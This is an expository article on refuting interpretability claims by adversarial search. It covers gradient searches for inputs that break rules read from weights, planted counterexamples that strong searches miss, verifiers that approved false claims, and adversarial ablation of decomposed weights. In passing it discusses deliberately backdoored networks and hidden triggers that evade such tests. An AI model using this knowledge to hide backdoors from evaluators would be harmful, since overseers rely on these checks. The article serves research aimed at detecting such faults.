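A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong without any warning. Random samples of a yes-or-no outcome come with a margin of error that holds for any network. The theorem for wide networks averages over random weights, so it gives no such margin for weights chosen to mislead the estimator. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation either. The Alignment Research Center accepts this because an explanation built during training could be accurate on average over the randomness of training. If explanations had to be checkable, the estimator would need more time, by a factor of about the size of the weights, and the Center doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

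## How can a search for bad inputs refute a claim read from weights?

A rule read from a network's weights can be wrong without any warning. One way to test it is *adversarial search*, which looks for the input on which the rule fails worst. A single counterexample refutes the rule, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim in full, with its domain X and tolerance t: for every x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ t, where f is the network and g the description.
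2. Turn the claim into a quantity to maximise, the gap e(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. The claim is false exactly when the gap exceeds t somewhere in X.
3. Pick a starting point in X and climb. For vectors, compute the slope of the gap with respect to each input number and take a small step uphill. If the step leaves X, move back to the nearest point inside it, then repeat. This method is called *projected gradient ascent*. For token sequences, replace one token at a time and keep the replacement that widens the gap most.
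4. Start again from many other points and keep the largest gap.
5. Check that the input found is really in X, then run the original network and the description on it.

Trying every replacement takes a lot of computation. A sequence of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million one-token changes, and testing each one requires a run of the network. Searchers therefore try only a shortlist of replacements. For their milder rewordings, Ladner and Althoff allowed only synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

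The search should maximise the gap between the network's output and the output predicted by the description read from its weights, rather than the network's loss. If a network answers 5 to "2 + 2" and the description predicts 5, the input exposes a fault in the network but supports the description.

Some claims are yes-or-no, for example that the network always chooses the same class as the description. A gradient search can't optimise this agreement directly, because small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged. The searcher can instead maximise the network's score for some other class minus its score for the description's class. If this difference becomes positive, the claim is false.

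### A rule that holds on all the test data

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

Suppose at least one of the two inputs is 0 in every test example, as happens when two features never appear together. Their sum is then at most 1, so the second neuron never switches on. Someone who reads the first neuron's weights and ignores the second will conclude that the network adds its inputs, and this rule is exactly right on every test example.

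Suppose the claim is that the rule holds on the whole square with a tolerance of 0.1. The gap between the rule and the network is 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). A search that starts at (0.9, 0.7) finds a gap of 0.4 and a slope of 4 in each input. A step of 0.05 times the slope leads to (1.1, 0.9), and projection onto the square moves that point to (1, 0.9), where the gap is 1.6. The next step ends at (1, 1), where the rule gives 2 and the network outputs 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. This gap of 2 exceeds the tolerance, so the rule is false on the square.

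A search that starts at (0.3, 0.4) stays there, because the second neuron is off and the gap has no slope. The gap has a slope in only an eighth of the square, so 20 random starts would all miss that region about 7% of the time. More inputs make this much worse. If the second neuron needed the sum of ten inputs to exceed 9.5, only about one random start in 3.7 billion would switch it on.

The searcher can use the weights to get around this by maximizing the ignored neuron's pre-activation instead of the gap. The pre-activation rises with every input whether or not the neuron is on, so from any starting point the search reaches the corner where all the inputs are 1. Pearce and colleagues similarly used weights to choose a direction of attack when they built adversarial masks from eigenvectors.

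### What success and failure mean

A violation refutes the claim on every domain that contains the input found, but not on a smaller one that leaves it out.

When a search fails, the largest gap it found is a lower bound on the worst error. If a search of the square stopped at a gap of 0.4, we would know only that the worst error is at least 0.4. An upper bound has to come from a certificate. Here, the sum never exceeds 2, so the second neuron never exceeds 0.5 and the gap never exceeds 2. With both bounds, we could refute every tolerance below 0.4 and prove every tolerance from 2 upwards, but the rest would remain open. The successful search found a gap of 2, which equals the upper bound, so the worst error is exactly 2. For the replacement models that Ladner and Althoff studied, the two bounds usually differed.

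### Counterexamples that strong searches miss

A search can miss a counterexample that exists, even after millions of steps. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by planting counterexamples and then searching for them. They trained each of 26 small classifiers, with 10 to 75 inputs, to give the wrong answer at ten chosen points, each within a small box around a different example, and to resist attack everywhere else in the boxes. The strongest test used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, plus a standard collection of other attacks, and found no counterexample in 206 of the 260 boxes, although every box contained one.

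Two features of the design made the points hard to find. Each point sat close to a randomly chosen corner of its box, and a box with 75 inputs has about 4 × 10²² corners. The training also targeted a very small margin for the wrong class, because a large margin made the point easier to find. In one network whose boxes had a radius of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly.

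Zhou and colleagues' networks were trained to resist this kind of search, so the miss rate for ordinary networks may be much lower. But a network with a deliberate backdoor could be closer to theirs than to ordinary ones. Before treating a failed search as strong evidence, it seems sensible to plant a few known exceptions in a copy of the network and check whether the search finds them.

The planted points also exposed false proofs. An older version of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 19 of the 20 false claims about small vision transformers. Two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, approved false claims about networks that average over small windows of an image. Both verifiers used a software library that wrongly assumed the windows never overlap or leave gaps, a bug its developers have since fixed. A later version of the benchmark supplied the false claims in *The 6th International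 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Exceptions that may not matter

In the two-input example, someone could legitimately reply that (1, 1) never occurs, provided they restrict the claim to cases where at least one input is 0. The rule is exactly true there because the sum can't reach 1.5. But the restricted claim depends on the two features never appearing together, a fact about the world that the weights can't establish.

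A search over vectors may find a counterexample that no text produces. The searcher can then look for a token sequence with the same effect, or restrict the claim to token sequences and search again. Any restriction should have a reason other than the counterexample itself. Otherwise, people could exclude every counterexample as it turns up, leaving only the trivial claim that the rule holds wherever it holds.

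### Searching for inputs that break a circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches the full model on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs where the match was worst, using three published circuits. The first covers *indirect object identification*, where the model reads a sentence such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" and should continue with "Mary". The second predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The third completes a range of years with a number larger than the starting one.

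To run a circuit alone, they replaced the output of every part outside it with that part's output on a different prompt. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the gap for all million pairs. The gap was the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ:

| Task | Mean gap | 99th percentile | Largest gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
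| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a gap of 14.64 would arise if the model were certain of one token and the circuit gave that token a probability of about one in 2 million. Many of the worst cases for indirect objects involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might produce larger gaps. The year circuit matched the model best, giving the same top answer even in its ten worst cases.

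Some of the failures may come from the replacements. Seven of the ten worst cases for Python parameters used the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit then tended to predict "file". The original studies paired prompts more restrictively, so the claim that failed here, that the circuit matches the model whichever prompt supplies the replacements, is stronger than the one they tested.

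This search sampled at random without any climbing, so its samples support a statistical statement about how common large gaps are. Among 1,049 independent samples, the sixth-largest gap is above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. That limits the gap on all but 1% of cases and gives no limit for the rest. The million pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile.

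### The model's own mistakes as test inputs

Exceptions are easier to look for among the inputs that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small choose the same one of two names as the model. With the parts outside the circuit held at average values, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Where the circuits disagreed with the model on those errors, they gave the right answer, because there were only two names to choose from.

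Because the model's errors are rare, a circuit can miss all of them and still have high average agreement with the model. In one test set, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so such a circuit could agree with it more than 99% of the time.

Part of the gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and any small difference between circuit and model can reverse a near-tie. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on other tasks shrank or disappeared. On hard science questions, for example, a circuit for a Llama model agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors. The gap for indirect objects remained.

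They then asked which omitted parts caused the errors. They searched 3,574 candidates, each an attention head at a particular kind of position, and selected 63 to put back into the published circuit. On fresh prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or simply shifting the scores towards the wrong name worked less well. The exceptions therefore refuted the circuit as a full description and also helped to locate what it had left out.

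Giving errors more weight during the original search for a circuit helped less. When errors counted for half of the total, reproduction of errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related weakness: no single combination of search method and measure recovered the whole known circuit for this task.

### Letting a language model write the counterexamples

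A search for bad inputs can also refute claims about features. Several studies have identified "reasoning" features in sparse autoencoders by looking for those more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few words or phrases associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

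For features that passed this test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature responds to and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the feature to at least half its highest level on real reasoning. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should leave the feature below 5% of that level. The model had up to ten attempts and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way passed this second test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

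These counterexamples are ordinary text, so nobody can dismiss them as vectors that no prompt produces. But they refute a very strong claim, that a feature responds to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could mix such cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. The language model also made the final judgment on each feature, though it could use the measured activations.

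### Searching over what to remove

An adversary can also leave the input alone and search over ways of damaging the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this at Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, splits a model's weights into simple pieces, of which each text should need only a few. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters:

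1. Write each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of pieces, where each piece is the product of one column and one row. There are 38,912 pieces, plus a leftover for each matrix so that the total is exact.
2. Train a second network to give every piece an importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token of a text.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g)·r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
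4. Choose the values of r by projected gradient ascent, to push the model's predictions as far as possible from the original ones. Then adjust the pieces and their importances to reduce the damage, and repeat.

About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

The training also used random values of r, but these turned out to be a weak test by themselves. When the researchers trained without an adversary, a later adversarial search could find values of r that made the predictions worse than random ones. With the adversary included, the final evaluation gave a KL divergence of 0.24 for random removals and 0.93 for adversarial ones. (The comparison isn't quite even, because the random test covered only a random selection of the matrices at a time.) Longer searches did far more damage:

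| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So 160 steps are enough to make the model much worse than uniform guessing by removing only pieces the method labelled wholly or partly unimportant. Stopping at 20 steps would have made the decomposition look far better.

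Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add 0.1 or −0.1 to some score, with random signs. Together they typically shift the score by about 1. An adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts it by about 5, although no ordinary use of the model would remove exactly those pieces. To make it harder for the adversary to tailor its removals this way, the evaluation uses the same values of r for a whole batch of 128 texts.

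They argue that explanations of single texts can add up to an explanation of the model only if the decomposition has some robustness. Without it, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Keeping only the right piece would reproduce the output perfectly, but the pieces would reveal nothing about how the model computes. If unimportant pieces can be kept or removed freely, the pieces needed for two different texts can be combined, and the result should still handle both. They consider it unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

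The universal claim here is that, on each text in the data, every allowed way of shrinking the unimportant pieces leaves the output nearly unchanged. This can be true when a claim about every input is false. In the two-input network, the second neuron is off on all the test data, so shrinking it by any amount changes nothing there, but the rule that ignores it has an error of 2 at (1, 1). A claim about every input can also be true when the claim about removals is false. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x equals x on every input, so no search over inputs can refute the description "x", but removing only one of the two ReLU terms changes the output by up to 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

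Pessimal ablation, which Gross and colleagues used in their proofs, also gives the ignored parts their worst values, but it calculates a bound that holds whatever values those parts take. A verifier provides a similar guarantee for the patching-robust circuits of Hadad and colleagues, in networks with a few dozen parts. Adversarial parameter decomposition works on a much larger model but gives only the worst damage that its search found. Its texts come from ordinary data, so it would miss a hidden trigger that never appears in them. Testing the decomposition on every input would mean searching over the text and the removals together.
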